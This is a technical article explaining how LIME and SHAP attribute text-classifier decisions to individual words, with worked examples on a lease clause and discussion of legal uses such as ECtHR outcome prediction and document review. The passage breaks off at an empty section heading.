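# SHAP and LIME for explaining text classifiers, and their suitability for legal use

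## Text classifiers in legal work and what it means to explain one

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, 2016) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations, 2017) are methods for showing which words led a text classifier to put a text in one category rather than another. In their general forms, neither needs access to the inside of the model. They remove words from the text, record how the model's output changes, and use those changes to score each word. Legal researchers adopted both methods because much legal work consists of sorting texts and lawyers expect reasons for a result. It is less clear whether a list of scored words should count as a reason, and what the law requires is a separate question.

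A text classifier is a model that assigns a text, which can be anything from a single sentence to a long judgment, to one or more categories. It usually gives a probability for each category. If the categories exclude one another, a function called softmax makes the probabilities add up to one. If a text may belong to several categories or to none, a sigmoid function gives each category a separate probability. In *LexGLUE*, a collection of seven English legal datasets for testing language models, Chalkidis, Jana and colleagues (2021) used softmax for contract provisions with a single topic each and sigmoid for human rights cases that may involve several articles. With a sigmoid, someone must also choose the threshold a probability has to reach for the category to be assigned. LIME and SHAP explain the probability, so they cannot explain the choice of threshold.

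### Where lawyers and courts use classifiers

Classifying clauses by type is the smallest of these jobs and perhaps the easiest to picture. For *Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language*, Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues (2022) collected labels for 7,092 sentences from 23 lease contracts, marking each as an obligation, entitlement, prohibition or permission, or as the absence of an obligation or entitlement. The label depends on whose position is at issue. For example, a sentence requiring the tenant to pay rent is an obligation for the tenant and an entitlement for the landlord. A list of keywords is not enough to assign these labels, because "shall", which made up 44.6% of the phrases that annotators picked out as carrying the legal meaning, signalled obligations, entitlements and the lack of either. The same task arises with statutes. *Interpreting the sentence classification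 of legal texts using LIME*, a tutorial for the explanation software DIANNA, applies LIME to a classifier that predicts whether a sentence of EU legislation lays down an obligation or prohibition.

Predicting case outcomes is more ambitious. The standard English-language example comes from the European Court of Human Rights (ECtHR), which hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. The classifier takes the facts of a case and predicts which articles of the Convention the court found violated. Researchers test it on cases the court has already decided, so "prediction" here means recovering a known result from a description of the facts.

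In litigation, particularly in the United States, each side may have to hand over documents covered by the other side's request. Lawyers call these documents responsive and the use of classifiers to find them predictive coding or technology-assisted review. In *Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*, Chhatwal, Keeling and colleagues (2019) used data from one concluded matter in which attorneys had coded 688,294 documents by hand and found 41,739 of them responsive. The researchers report that many attorneys regard the technology as a black box and are puzzled when it gives a high score to a document with no obviously responsive content.

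The labels in such a matter are open to dispute. In *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed a review of 45,004 documents from the opioid litigation. A classifier trained on only 2,000 decisions by first-pass reviewers matched a commercial generative AI tool. But those reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents that a subject expert considered responsive, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents that the reviewers had accepted. A classifier trained on such decisions reproduces one group's reading of the request. An explanation of its output can show which words drive that reading, but not whether the reading is right.

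In Brazil, text classifiers help route appeals. The country's courts have a backlog of around 79 million lawsuits, and Depieri and Meier (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence In Brazilian Courts*, count 140 AI projects that 62 of the 91 courts declared in 2023, though 77 of these were still at the planning or initial stage. An appeal to the Supreme Court must raise a constitutional question of "general repercussion", meaning one that matters beyond the parties' dispute, and the court keeps a list of topics that meet this requirement. The court's system Victor suggests the relevant topics for an appeal in about five seconds, and court officials then validate them, according to IRCAI's *Victor*, an entry in a directory of public-sector AI tools. A later system, *LegalAnalytics*, also matches each appeal to a topic and uses LIME to highlight the passages that led to the match.

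Large language models can now do this kind of sorting from instructions, without labelled training examples. *Gender, Sexual Orientation, and the One-Year Refugee Bar* (2026) used Qwen3.5, a model that anyone can download, to categorise Canadian refugee decisions. A stronger model, used as the benchmark, gave the same label to about 95% of the claims that Qwen3.5 labelled late. Of the 46 claims that the benchmark labelled late, Qwen3.5 identified 37 and labelled most of the other nine unclear. LIME and SHAP work best with a number that can change when a word is removed, so a label of "late" or "unclear" on its own gives them little to measure. A user who wants to apply them to a prompted model should also obtain a probability for its label.

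### LEGAL-BERT and the Strasbourg cases

Much of the research on explaining legal classifiers uses BERT, an older and smaller kind of model that Google released in 2018. BERT learns by predicting hidden words in large amounts of unlabelled text. Researchers then add a classification layer and continue training on labelled examples, which is called fine-tuning. Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2020), in *LEGAL-BERT*, trained models of this design on 12 GB of English legislation, court cases and contracts. The standard version has 110 million parameters, which is very small by present standards, and accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time.

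That limit is a serious problem for judgments. The ECtHR corpus in LexGLUE contains 11,000 cases, 9,000 of them for training, and its labels cover ten articles of the Convention. El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, found that the training documents have a median length of 984 words, that the longest has 35,416, and that 79.6% exceed the 512-token limit. They kept the first 256 and last 256 tokens and discarded the middle. No explanation of such a classifier can give weight to a fact in the discarded text, even if the court's decision depended on it.

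A less drastic way to fit in a long case is to encode each paragraph separately and then combine the results. Chalkidis and colleagues did this for LexGLUE, using up to 64 paragraphs of 128 tokens each. In their preliminary trials, ordinary BERT without this arrangement scored 12.2% lower at identifying violated articles. However, the arrangement makes the path from word to answer more complicated, and an explanation method has to divide the credit among many more words.

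Comparing studies of this corpus also requires knowing which labels each one used. LexGLUE's Task A labels cases with the articles the court found violated, and Task B with the articles the applicant alleged were violated. El Kacemi and colleagues used the Task A files but describe the labels as alleged violations. The labels are also very uneven. Article 6, the right to a fair trial, applies to 52.3% of the training cases, and Article 9, on freedom of religion, to 0.5%, so a description of the classifier based on all the cases together will mostly describe how it handles Article 6.

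### Attributions, and a clause from a lease

Real cases are too long for working through an explanation by hand. Take instead a classifier that scores how likely a sentence in a lease is to be a prohibition, and give it "The tenant may not sublet". Suppose that a user can mask three of the words, "may", "not" and "sublet". Masking a word means deleting it or putting a neutral token in its place. "The tenant" always stays. Three words that can each be present or absent make eight versions of the sentence, and the classifier gives every version a score:

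| Words kept | Prohibition score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.10 |
| may | 0.10 |
| not | 0.30 |
| sublet | 0.10 |
| may + not | 0.60 |
| may + sublet | 0.10 |
| not + sublet | 0.30 |
| may + not + sublet | 0.90 |

The numbers are invented, but the behaviour is plausible. In the leases that Sancheti and colleagues studied, "may" was the most common sign of a permission and "may not" was the third most common sign of a prohibition, so it makes sense for a classifier of such sentences to treat "may not" differently from "may" and "not" separately. In the table, adding "may" alone doesn't change the score, but adding it when "not" is present doubles the score. "Sublet" changes the score only when both other words are present. The full sentence scores 0.80 more than the version without any of the three words, and it is far from obvious how much of that difference to attribute to each word.

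An attribution answers that question with a signed number for each word or token, positive if the word pushed the score up and negative if it pushed the score down. The attributions for this one sentence are a local explanation. A global explanation describes how the classifier behaves over many texts, for instance by ranking the words that most often push lease clauses towards "prohibition". *Explainable NLLP*, by Resck, Moreno-Vera and colleagues, surveyed 40 works on explaining language models in law and found that most dealt with classification and only a few offered global explanations. Those few used models simple enough for a reader to inspect directly. None of the 40 built a global explanation after the fact for a model too complex to read, as combining many LIME or SHAP results would do.

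Some lawyers doubt the value of word-by-word scores. Chhatwal and colleagues considered a long list of weighted words a poor fit for document review, where a classifier may draw on tens of thousands of words and phrases. They preferred to point the attorney to a passage of 50 to 200 words. Their objection is strong for a judgment, but it doesn't apply to a five-word clause.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

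Suppose one explanation of the lease clause attributes the result entirely to "not", and another divides it between "may" and "not". A property lawyer might accept either one. That would show that the explanations are plausible, meaning convincing to a human reader, but not that they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the classifier relied on. Checking faithfulness requires going back to the scores.

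Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse plausibility with faithfulness and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, because it gives the judge unwarranted confidence in the prediction, whereas an odd explanation would at least have made the judge cautious.

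Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human approval has no place in a test of faithfulness, because a person who could judge whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also argue that an explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. The argument seems sound, and it implies that when lawyers rate explanations in a study, their ratings are evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness, though they still matter for whether lawyers will use a tool.

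Tests of an explanation's faithfulness usually rerun the classifier with only the top-ranked words (sufficiency) or with those words removed (comprehensiveness), and measure how its score changes. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will differ from the model's behavior on some inputs and should not be expected to pass perfectly. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of text, rather than label it faithful or unfaithful.

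### What "consistency" can mean

People also ask that explanations be consistent, and they mean several different things by it.

The simplest test is stability on repeated runs. The same method is applied twice to the same text and classifier, and the attributions are compared. For the lease clause, they should match exactly if the method uses all eight masked versions. A 512-token text has 2^512 possible versions, so the software has to sample them, and a different sample may give different attributions. El Kacemi and colleagues used 128 masked versions per case in their SHAP calculations, a quarter of the number of tokens in a full-length input.

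Another requirement is that similar texts should receive similar explanations if the classifier's outputs are also similar. Jacovi and Goldberg find this assumption behind many tests of faithfulness. The condition about outputs matters in law, where "The tenant may sublet" and "The tenant may not sublet" differ by one word but have opposite effects. A method that explained both in the same way would be failing. The test is still awkward to apply because words, unlike pixel brightness, cannot change by a very small amount.

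LIME and SHAP may rank the words of a clause differently for the same classifier, leaving a lawyer with two explanations of one decision. A single method may also give different explanations for two classifiers that make the same predictions. Some researchers treat that as proof that the method is unfaithful because they assume that models making the same predictions must reason in the same way, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg spell out. The assumption is doubtful when the models are only known to agree on a test set. Two classifiers could both identify every prohibition in a collection of leases, one because of the word "not" and the other because of "sublet", and a faithful method should show that difference.

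The Shapley consistency property is a mathematical guarantee from the theory behind SHAP. If the lease classifier changes so that a word adds at least as much to the score as before, whichever other words are present, that word's Shapley value will not fall. For example, if the score for the full sentence rose from 0.90 to 0.95 and the rest of the table stayed the same, none of the three words could lose value. The guarantee covers exact Shapley values and does not ensure that two sampled estimates of them will agree.

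## How LIME explains a single classification

Adding up one fixed number per word cannot reproduce the lease classifier's scores, because "may" affects the score only when "not" is also present, and "sublet" only when both are. LIME therefore approximates the scores with a linear model, called the surrogate model, which gives each word one coefficient. It fits this model to the classifier's scores for masked versions of the text and presents the coefficients as attributions. The surrogate only needs to approximate the classifier near one text, so LIME fits a new one for every prediction.

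### From a text to a list of coefficients

LIME first splits the text into words and lists the distinct ones. It then makes masked copies of the text. For each copy, according to *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020), the software draws a random number between one and the number of distinct words, then deletes that many words, also chosen at random. A copy of a text with 30 distinct words is therefore as likely to lose 29 of them as to lose one. The classifier scores every copy for the category the user wants explained.

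The results form a table with one row per copy. Each distinct word has a column, which holds a 1 if the copy kept the word and a 0 if not. A final column holds the classifier's probability. LIME gives more weight to the rows closest to the original text, selects a few words, and fits a linear regression that predicts the probability from those words' columns.

The LIME software's documentation lists defaults for text of 5,000 samples and at most ten words in the explanation. The software uses ridge regression, which adds a small penalty for large coefficients. For explanations of up to six words, it adds words one at a time. For longer ones, it first fits all the words and keeps those with the largest coefficients. Interpreto, a library with its own version of LIME, defaults to 100 masked copies, so two LIME explanations may rest on very different amounts of evidence.

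By default, the software deletes every occurrence of a chosen word at once. This matters particularly for legal text, because all the instances of "not" in a judgment disappear together and share a single coefficient. According to the documentation, the alternative setting is only for classifiers that use word order, as BERT does. With that setting, each position in the text gets its own coefficient, and the software replaces a hidden word with "UNKWORDZ" instead of deleting it.

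### The objective and the kernel

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, define the explanation of a text x as the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where f is the classifier, L is the surrogate's error near x, and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The error is a weighted sum of squares over the masked copies z:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

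For text, Ω is zero if the surrogate uses no more than a chosen number of words, and infinite otherwise. Because this is a fixed limit, nobody has to decide how much extra accuracy would justify adding a word.

The weight π(z) comes from a function called the kernel:

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ, the kernel width, sets how fast the weight falls as the distance grows. LIME uses cosine distance for text. If a copy keeps k of the d distinct words, the distance is 1 − √(k/d), so the weight depends on how many words are missing, not which ones. Deleting "not" from the lease clause moves the copy as far from the original as deleting "the", although only deleting "not" reverses the meaning.

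The default width for text is 25. As Mardaoui and Garreau explain, this corresponds to 0.25 on the ordinary scale because the code multiplies the cosine distance by 100, and the code also divides by 2σ² rather than σ². This is a generous definition of "near", since a copy that has lost half its words still gets a weight of about 0.50, while one that has lost nine tenths gets about 0.02.

### The lease clause worked through

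If all eight versions of "The tenant may not sublet" count equally and the surrogate has no ridge penalty, each coefficient is the average score of the four versions that keep the word minus the average score of the four that lack it. For "may", this is 0.425 − 0.200 = 0.225. Alternatively, each removed word could halve a version's weight, so that the full sentence would count eight times as much as the version missing all three words.

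| | Equal weights | Weight halved for each removed word |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of "may" | 0.225 | 0.333 |
| Coefficient of "not" | 0.425 | 0.533 |
| Coefficient of "sublet" | 0.075 | 0.133 |
| Intercept | −0.050 | −0.211 |
| Surrogate's score for the full sentence (classifier: 0.90) | 0.675 | 0.789 |

The second surrogate is closer to the classifier on the sentence the user asked about, but this makes it less accurate elsewhere. When all three words are removed, the classifier's score is 0.10, and the first surrogate is off by 0.15 and the second by 0.31.

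As the kernel narrows further and the weight of the masked versions shrinks towards zero, the coefficients approach 0.60, 0.80 and 0.30, the drops in the score when "may", "not" or "sublet" alone is removed. The surrogate now matches the full sentence exactly, but its coefficients add up to 1.70, although a probability can change by at most 1. The choice of kernel therefore affects what a coefficient means. With a wide kernel, it is roughly the word's average effect across many fragments of the sentence, and with a very narrow one, it is the effect of deleting that word from the sentence as written. A lawyer might well prefer the second, but can't tell from the output which of the two a coefficient is closer to.

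The software would not reproduce either column of the table, because it samples at random and every random copy loses at least one word. The full sentence is only one of the 5,000 rows in the regression. If these three words were the only ones that could be deleted, the default settings would give about 0.18 for "may", 0.38 for "not" and −0.05 for "sublet", even though "sublet" never lowers the classifier's score. Apart from the original, only copies without "sublet" keep both "may" and "not", so the regression associates the absence of "sublet" with a higher score. This effect is weaker in longer texts, because many copies keep any given pair of words.

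### What a linear surrogate leaves out

Each of the classifier's eight scores starts at 0.10, then rises by 0.20 if "not" is present, by 0.30 if "may" and "not" are both present, and by another 0.30 if all three words are present. Combinations of words therefore account for three quarters of the rise from 0.10 to 0.90.

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that, apart from sampling noise, LIME's explanation of a sum of models is the sum of its explanations of each model. The equal-weight coefficients can therefore be traced back to the rule. LIME splits the 0.30 for "may" and "not" into 0.15 each, and gives each word 0.075 for the 0.30 that requires all three. Adding the 0.20 for "not" alone gives coefficients of 0.225 for "may", 0.425 for "not" and 0.075 for the third word. These coefficients credit sensible words but don't show that the words had to occur together. The surrogate gives "The tenant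 may sublet" a prohibition score of 0.25, while the classifier gives it 0.10.

Mardaoui and Garreau also studied models that output 1 only when every word in some set is present. They showed that LIME gives large positive coefficients to the words in the set and small ones to the rest. Their formulas give each word of a required pair a coefficient of about 0.5 when the text is long and the kernel is very wide. But a model that adds 0.5 for each of the two words would get the same explanation. So a lawyer who saw high scores for "may" and "not" could not tell whether the classifier had learned that "may not" expresses a prohibition or was counting the two words separately.

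Theoretical analysis supports LIME more strongly for simpler models, where the correct explanation is known. If a model checks for a single word, LIME gives that word a coefficient of one and all others zero. If a model adds up weighted word frequencies, each coefficient is roughly proportional to the word's contribution. However, this analysis concerns models that represent a text as word frequencies, so it does not cover BERT.

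Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the text. They suggested measuring how well the surrogate fits the masked copies and showing the user the result. The software calculates this fit as R², the share of the variation in the classifier's scores that the surrogate accounts for, and anyone who relies on a LIME explanation should check it first. In the lease example, R² is 0.78 with equal weights and 0.84 with the halved ones.

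### Kernel width and sample size

There is no agreed way to choose the kernel width. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments, the word "came" had a negative coefficient at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one at any width above 0.2. The coefficient is therefore positive at the default width of 0.25, but Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principle that favours that value. *BayLIME* (2020), which proposes a Bayesian version of the method, likewise reports no effective way to find the best setting. *Green LIME* (2025) explains that the choice is hard because a strongly non-linear classifier needs a narrow kernel, but a user seeking an explanation generally does not know how non-linear the classifier is.

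Sample size is another problem with long documents. Mardaoui and Garreau give a number of samples that is enough to bring the coefficients close to stable values, but it grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so doubling a text's vocabulary multiplies it by 512. This worst-case number is probably far higher than ordinary use requires, since their experiments with 5,000 samples matched the theory well on texts of 29 and 35 distinct words. But a Strasbourg case may contain hundreds of distinct words, and the number of samples needed for the guarantee would then be too large to use in practice.

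Scoring more samples takes longer. In the DIANNA tutorial, scoring 2,000 masked copies of an 18-token sentence from EU legislation took more than two minutes. At that speed, the default 5,000 would take almost six. The sentence required a member state to inform the others of any authorisation it had granted. "Shall" had the highest coefficient, 0.171, followed by "inform" with 0.143 and "States" with 0.133, which makes sense for a classifier that detects legal obligations. The tutorial also discusses "of" and "under", and suggests that the model may have learned "States of" as part of the name of a regulated party. It does not mention that the full stop scored 0.121, more than either word. The 18 coefficients add up to 1.60, so the surrogate's output for the full sentence can be a valid probability only if its intercept is negative.

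### Masked text unlike anything in training

LIME's coefficients come almost entirely from fragments of text, and a classifier trained on complete sentences may behave oddly on fragments. Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, demonstrated this with a model that predicts from hospital discharge summaries whether a patient's stay was longer than the median. They wrote a short, medically coherent note and had LIME make 500 masked versions. The model gave 86 of them a probability above 0.75 for a long stay, including 0.778 for one that began "Patient a 65-year-old with type diabetes".

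The conclusion that such scores distort the explanation is reasonable, but the experiment does not establish by how much. The broken note still mentioned diabetes, chronic disease and nitroglycerin, so a model that relies on those words should still make a confident prediction. Nobody can tell from the score alone whether the model relied on those words or reacted arbitrarily to ungrammatical input.

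Miok and colleagues also collected the top ten tokens from 20 explanations and found underscores, numbers and words such as "no" and "and" among the most frequent. Filtering these out left more medical terms. They expect similar trouble with legal text, although they did not test any. Filtering would be a poor remedy there because standard lists of words to ignore often include "not", the word the classifier depends on most in the lease clause. Filtering could also hide a classifier's reliance on punctuation, which a faithful explanation should show.

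In long documents, deletion can also change which text the classifier reads. If it reads only the first 512 tokens, removing some of them brings later words within the limit. The score may then change because of words that played no part in the original prediction.

### Fluent variants written by language models

A more ambitious fix is to have a language model write the variants, so that the classifier scores only fluent text. Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLiMe* that LIME's variants contain only words from the original and may all fall into one category, in which case they reveal little about what would change the prediction. Their method generates variants with new vocabulary and ensures that every category is represented. It also returns the edits most likely to change the prediction.

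However, if free rewriting changes the verb, the tone and the word order together, the surrogate cannot separate their effects. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore keeps LIME's masks and uses the language model only to fill the gaps. For each mask, the model must leave the kept words unchanged and write one replacement for the rest. Half of the replacements should preserve the predicted category and half should push the text towards another. In the lease clause, this might turn "may not sublet" into "may freely sublet", which tests the importance of "not" with a sentence that a real lease could contain.

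They used 20 variants of each text, written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, to explain BERT classifiers' decisions on 150 short texts, 50 from each of three datasets. Human annotators had marked the words that justified the correct label. The scores below measure how well each method ranks the marked words above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking would score 0.5.

| Method | Film reviews | Hate speech | Grammatical errors |
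|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP (partition version) | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM comes first on all three datasets, but the size of its lead over LIME is doubtful. LIME scored much worse than chance on two of them, which is strange for a method whose usual fault is noise. Mihaila and colleagues give LIME's default kernel width as 0.75, but the default for text is 25. If they ran the text software with 0.75, a copy of the text missing one word in ten would have weighed less than one billionth, and LIME would have had almost nothing to learn from. LLiMe's result on hate speech also needs qualification, since it failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of those texts, probably because safety filters blocked the rewriting.

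Agreement with human annotators is also a measure of plausibility, although Mihaila and colleagues present it as fidelity to the classifier. LIME-LLM has a built-in advantage on this measure. The language model is given the category each replacement should aim for, and the method masks words that already look important, so the explanation can partly reflect what the language model associates with hateful or ungrammatical sentences. When GPT-4.1 wrote the variants instead, the score on film reviews fell from 0.681 to 0.578, although the classifier had not changed.

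Length is the main obstacle for legal documents. Twenty variants are too few to separate the effects of several hundred words, and Mihaila and colleagues tested only short texts. The idea looks more promising for single clauses, where a fluent replacement is easy to write and a lawyer can check whether it changes the legal meaning.

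## How SHAP explains a single classification

The full lease clause scores 0.80 more than the version without "may", "not" and "sublet", but LIME's coefficients for these words do not have to add up to 0.80. They add up to 0.725 with equal weights, 1.00 with the halved weights, and 1.70 when the kernel is very narrow. SHAP's attributions must add up to exactly 0.80. Many sets of three numbers add up to 0.80, so SHAP divides the total using a rule from game theory.

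### Words as players

A cooperative game consists of players and a payoff for every group they could form. The problem is how to divide the full group's payoff fairly among its members. In the lease clause, the players are the three words, and a group's payoff is the classifier's score when the sentence keeps only "The tenant" and the words in that group. The eight scores given earlier are therefore the payoffs for all the possible groups.

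Lloyd Shapley proposed a solution in 1953. Suppose that the words arrive one at a time, and that each one gets the change in the score that it causes on arrival. "Not" raises the score by 0.20 if it comes first and by 0.50 if only "may" is already there, so the result depends on the order. The Shapley value is the average over all possible orders:

| Order of arrival | may | not | sublet |
|---|---|---|---|
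| may, not, sublet | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| may, sublet, not | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| not, may, sublet | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| not, sublet, may | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| sublet, may, not | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| sublet, not, may | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

Every row adds up to 0.80, so the averages do too. The general formula for the value of word i is

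φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of words, v(S) is the score when only the words in S are present, and the sum runs over every group S that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S arrive before i. With three words, it is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both other words, and 1/6 when S contains one of them. "May" adds 0.30 when only "not" is present, 0.60 when both other words are, and nothing otherwise, so its value is 0.30/6 + 0.60/3 = 0.25.

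LIME with equal weights averages the same four differences but gives each a weight of one quarter, so the result is 0.225. Game theorists call this average the Banzhaf value. The two methods are therefore closely related, and they rank the words in this sentence in the same order.

### The properties behind the formula

Shapley proved that only one way of dividing the payoff has all four of these properties:

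- Efficiency: the values add up to the difference between the full group's payoff and the empty group's.
- Symmetry: two words that make the same difference in every combination get the same value.
- Dummy: a word that never changes the score gets zero.
- Additivity: if a score is the sum of two other scores, each word's value is the sum of its values for those two.

The lease classifier shows why the properties allow only one set of attributions. Above the starting 0.10, its score consists of the three rises already described: 0.20 for "not", 0.30 for "may" with "not", and 0.30 for all three words. Additivity allows each rise to be divided separately. Under the dummy property, a word gets no share of a rise that does not require it. Symmetry and efficiency then split the whole rise equally among the required words. "Not" must therefore get 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.45. The general proof, which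 Sarpong and Commey (2026) outline in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, breaks every game into parts of this kind. Equal-weight LIME distributes only 0.225 of the 0.30 rise that requires all three words, so no word receives the remaining 0.075.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), which introduced SHAP, uses a different list of properties. Local accuracy is efficiency applied to a model, so the score with nothing present plus all the attributions must equal the model's output. Missingness requires a zero attribution for any feature absent from the original input, which is automatic if the only features are the words of the text. The third property is Shapley consistency. For example, if the lease classifier's score for the full sentence rises from 0.90 to 0.95, the three words share the extra 0.05 equally and their values become 0.267, 0.467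 and 0.117.

LIME can violate consistency. With its default settings, it gave "sublet" a coefficient of about −0.05 for the lease classifier. It would give the word a coefficient of zero for a classifier that scored every version of the text the same. Adding "sublet" to any combination of the other words never lowers the lease classifier's score, so consistency requires a coefficient of zero or more.

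Lundberg and Lee's three properties are not enough to single out the Shapley value, contrary to their claim, as van Batenburg shows in a bachelor's thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025). The counterexample is a method that removes the features in one fixed order and gives each feature the resulting drop in the score. If the words in the lease clause are removed from left to right, "may" gets 0.60, "not" gets 0.20 and "sublet" gets 0. These values add up to 0.80, and the method satisfies consistency, but another order would give different values. Van Batenburg proves that the Shapley value is the only solution once symmetry is added and the conditions apply only to features present in the input. This corrects the argument for SHAP without changing the values SHAP produces.

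Even exact Shapley values are easy to misread as the effect of deleting a word. The value for "may" is 0.25, but deleting it would lower the score by 0.60. Like LIME's coefficients, the values also don't show whether the words had to occur together. A classifier that started at 0.10 and added 0.25, 0.45 and 0.10 for the individual words would get the same explanation. The Shapley-Taylor interaction index, an extension of Shapley values, can distinguish the two classifiers by also giving values to pairs of words. For the lease clause, it gives 0.20 to "not" alone, 0.40 to "may" with "not", and 0.10 to each of the other pairs. But a 512-token text has 130,816 pairs, too many for anyone to read.

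### What counts as a missing word

The Shapley properties determine how to divide a payoff once the game is fixed. Someone still has to decide what the classifier receives as input when a word is missing, and that decision can change the result. Sarpong and Commey call the choice of payoff function "often the most consequential modelling choice" in Shapley-based attribution.

Deletion is the simplest option. Deleting "not" leaves "The tenant may sublet", a natural sentence that tests what a lawyer would want to test. As in LIME, other deletions leave fragments and, in a long document, can change which text the classifier reads.

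According to its documentation, SHAP's text masker instead replaces each hidden token with the tokenizer's mask token, or with "..." if there is none. The remaining words keep their places unless the user chooses to collapse a run of masked tokens into one. BERT was trained on text containing mask tokens and learned to predict the words behind them, so a mask may not remove a word's influence completely. For example, BERT could predict "not" from a mask between "may" and "sublet".

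Suppose the classifier gives this masked version a score of 0.50, instead of the 0.10 it gives when "not" is deleted, and the other seven scores stay the same. The Shapley values become 0.317 for "may", 0.317 for "not" and 0.167 for "sublet". "Not" now ties with "may" instead of ranking first, although the classifier and its answer are the same. Both explanations satisfy all the properties, so the properties don't determine which is better.

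A third option is to fill the gaps from other texts. According to SHAP's documentation, its KernelExplainer replaces a missing feature with the values it takes in a background dataset and averages the resulting scores. This suits a classifier that represents texts as word counts, because a missing "not" can take its count from another lease. It suits BERT less well, because replacing a clause's fourth word with the fourth word of another lease would usually produce nonsense. The advantage is that the baseline is easy to interpret, since the attributions explain why this clause scores higher than the average background clause. The choice of background clauses therefore matters. If they are all prohibitions, their average score will be high, leaving little difference to explain.

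Lundberg and Lee's own, more demanding definition of the payoff of a group of words is the model's expected output given that those words are present. For the lease clause, this means averaging the output over realistic sentences that contain them. This avoids broken text, but it can give credit to a word that the classifier ignores. Suppose a classifier looks only for "not", and clauses about subletting usually contain "not". Knowing that a clause contains "sublet" then raises the expected score, so "sublet" gets a positive value. Deletion would give it a value of zero. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two kinds of payoff agree only if the features are independent, which words in a sentence are not. For someone checking what a classifier relied on, zero seems the better answer, even though it comes from less natural text.

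A classifier can favour one class even when a text is fully masked. SHAP's official example notebook *text plot* explains a classifier's scores for film reviews. With everything masked, the classifier gives three of the four individually displayed reviews about a 10% probability of being positive, and the fourth 33%. The classifier is the same each time, so the difference probably comes from the number of mask tokens. Attributions for different documents may therefore start from different baselines.

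The notebook reports its values in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), rather than as probabilities. On that scale, the values for the lease words are 1.22, 2.57 and 0.60, which add up to 4.39. "Not" accounts for 59% of the total, compared with 56% on the probability scale. The change is small here, but anyone comparing two SHAP explanations should check that they use the same scale.

### KernelSHAP: LIME's regression with another kernel

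KernelSHAP obtains Shapley values from the same kind of weighted regression on masked texts that LIME uses. Lundberg and Lee proved that the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if the regression includes every version, drops LIME's complexity penalty (Ω = 0), and uses the kernel

π(z) = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) · k · (n − k) ]

where k is the number of words that version z keeps and C(n, k) is the number of versions that keep k words. The weight is infinite when k is 0 or n. This forces the surrogate to match the classifier on the fully masked text and on the original, so the attributions have to add up to the difference between the two scores.

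With three words, the kernel gives each of the six remaining versions a weight of 1/3. The only difference from equal-weight LIME is then the infinite weight on the full text and the empty text, which changes the coefficients from 0.225, 0.425 and 0.075 to 0.25, 0.45 and 0.10.

The exact match at the ends makes SHAP's surrogate less accurate in between. It gives "The tenant may sublet" a score of 0.45, compared with 0.25 from equal-weight LIME and 0.10 from the classifier. Across all eight versions, its R² is 0.31, and LIME's is 0.78. LIME is therefore the better choice here for a user who wants a simple model that imitates the classifier. SHAP's coefficients are better suited to dividing up one score.

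SHAP and LIME also weight masked texts differently. Unlike LIME's kernel, the Shapley kernel is symmetric, so a version that keeps a single word counts as much as one that lacks a single word. For a 512-token text, excluding the fully masked and unmasked versions, about a third of the weight falls on versions that keep fewer than a tenth of the tokens, and another third on versions that keep more than nine tenths. SHAP is local in that it explains one prediction, but much of its evidence comes from texts very unlike the original.

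The current software also departs from the theory by default. Since version 0.47.0, KernelExplainer has selected ten features before estimating their values, so every other feature gets zero even if it affects the score. The attributions still add up to the right total, but two words that contribute equally may get different values if only one is selected, which would violate symmetry. A user who wants the estimate Lundberg and Lee describe has to turn this selection off.

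### What sampling does to the guarantees

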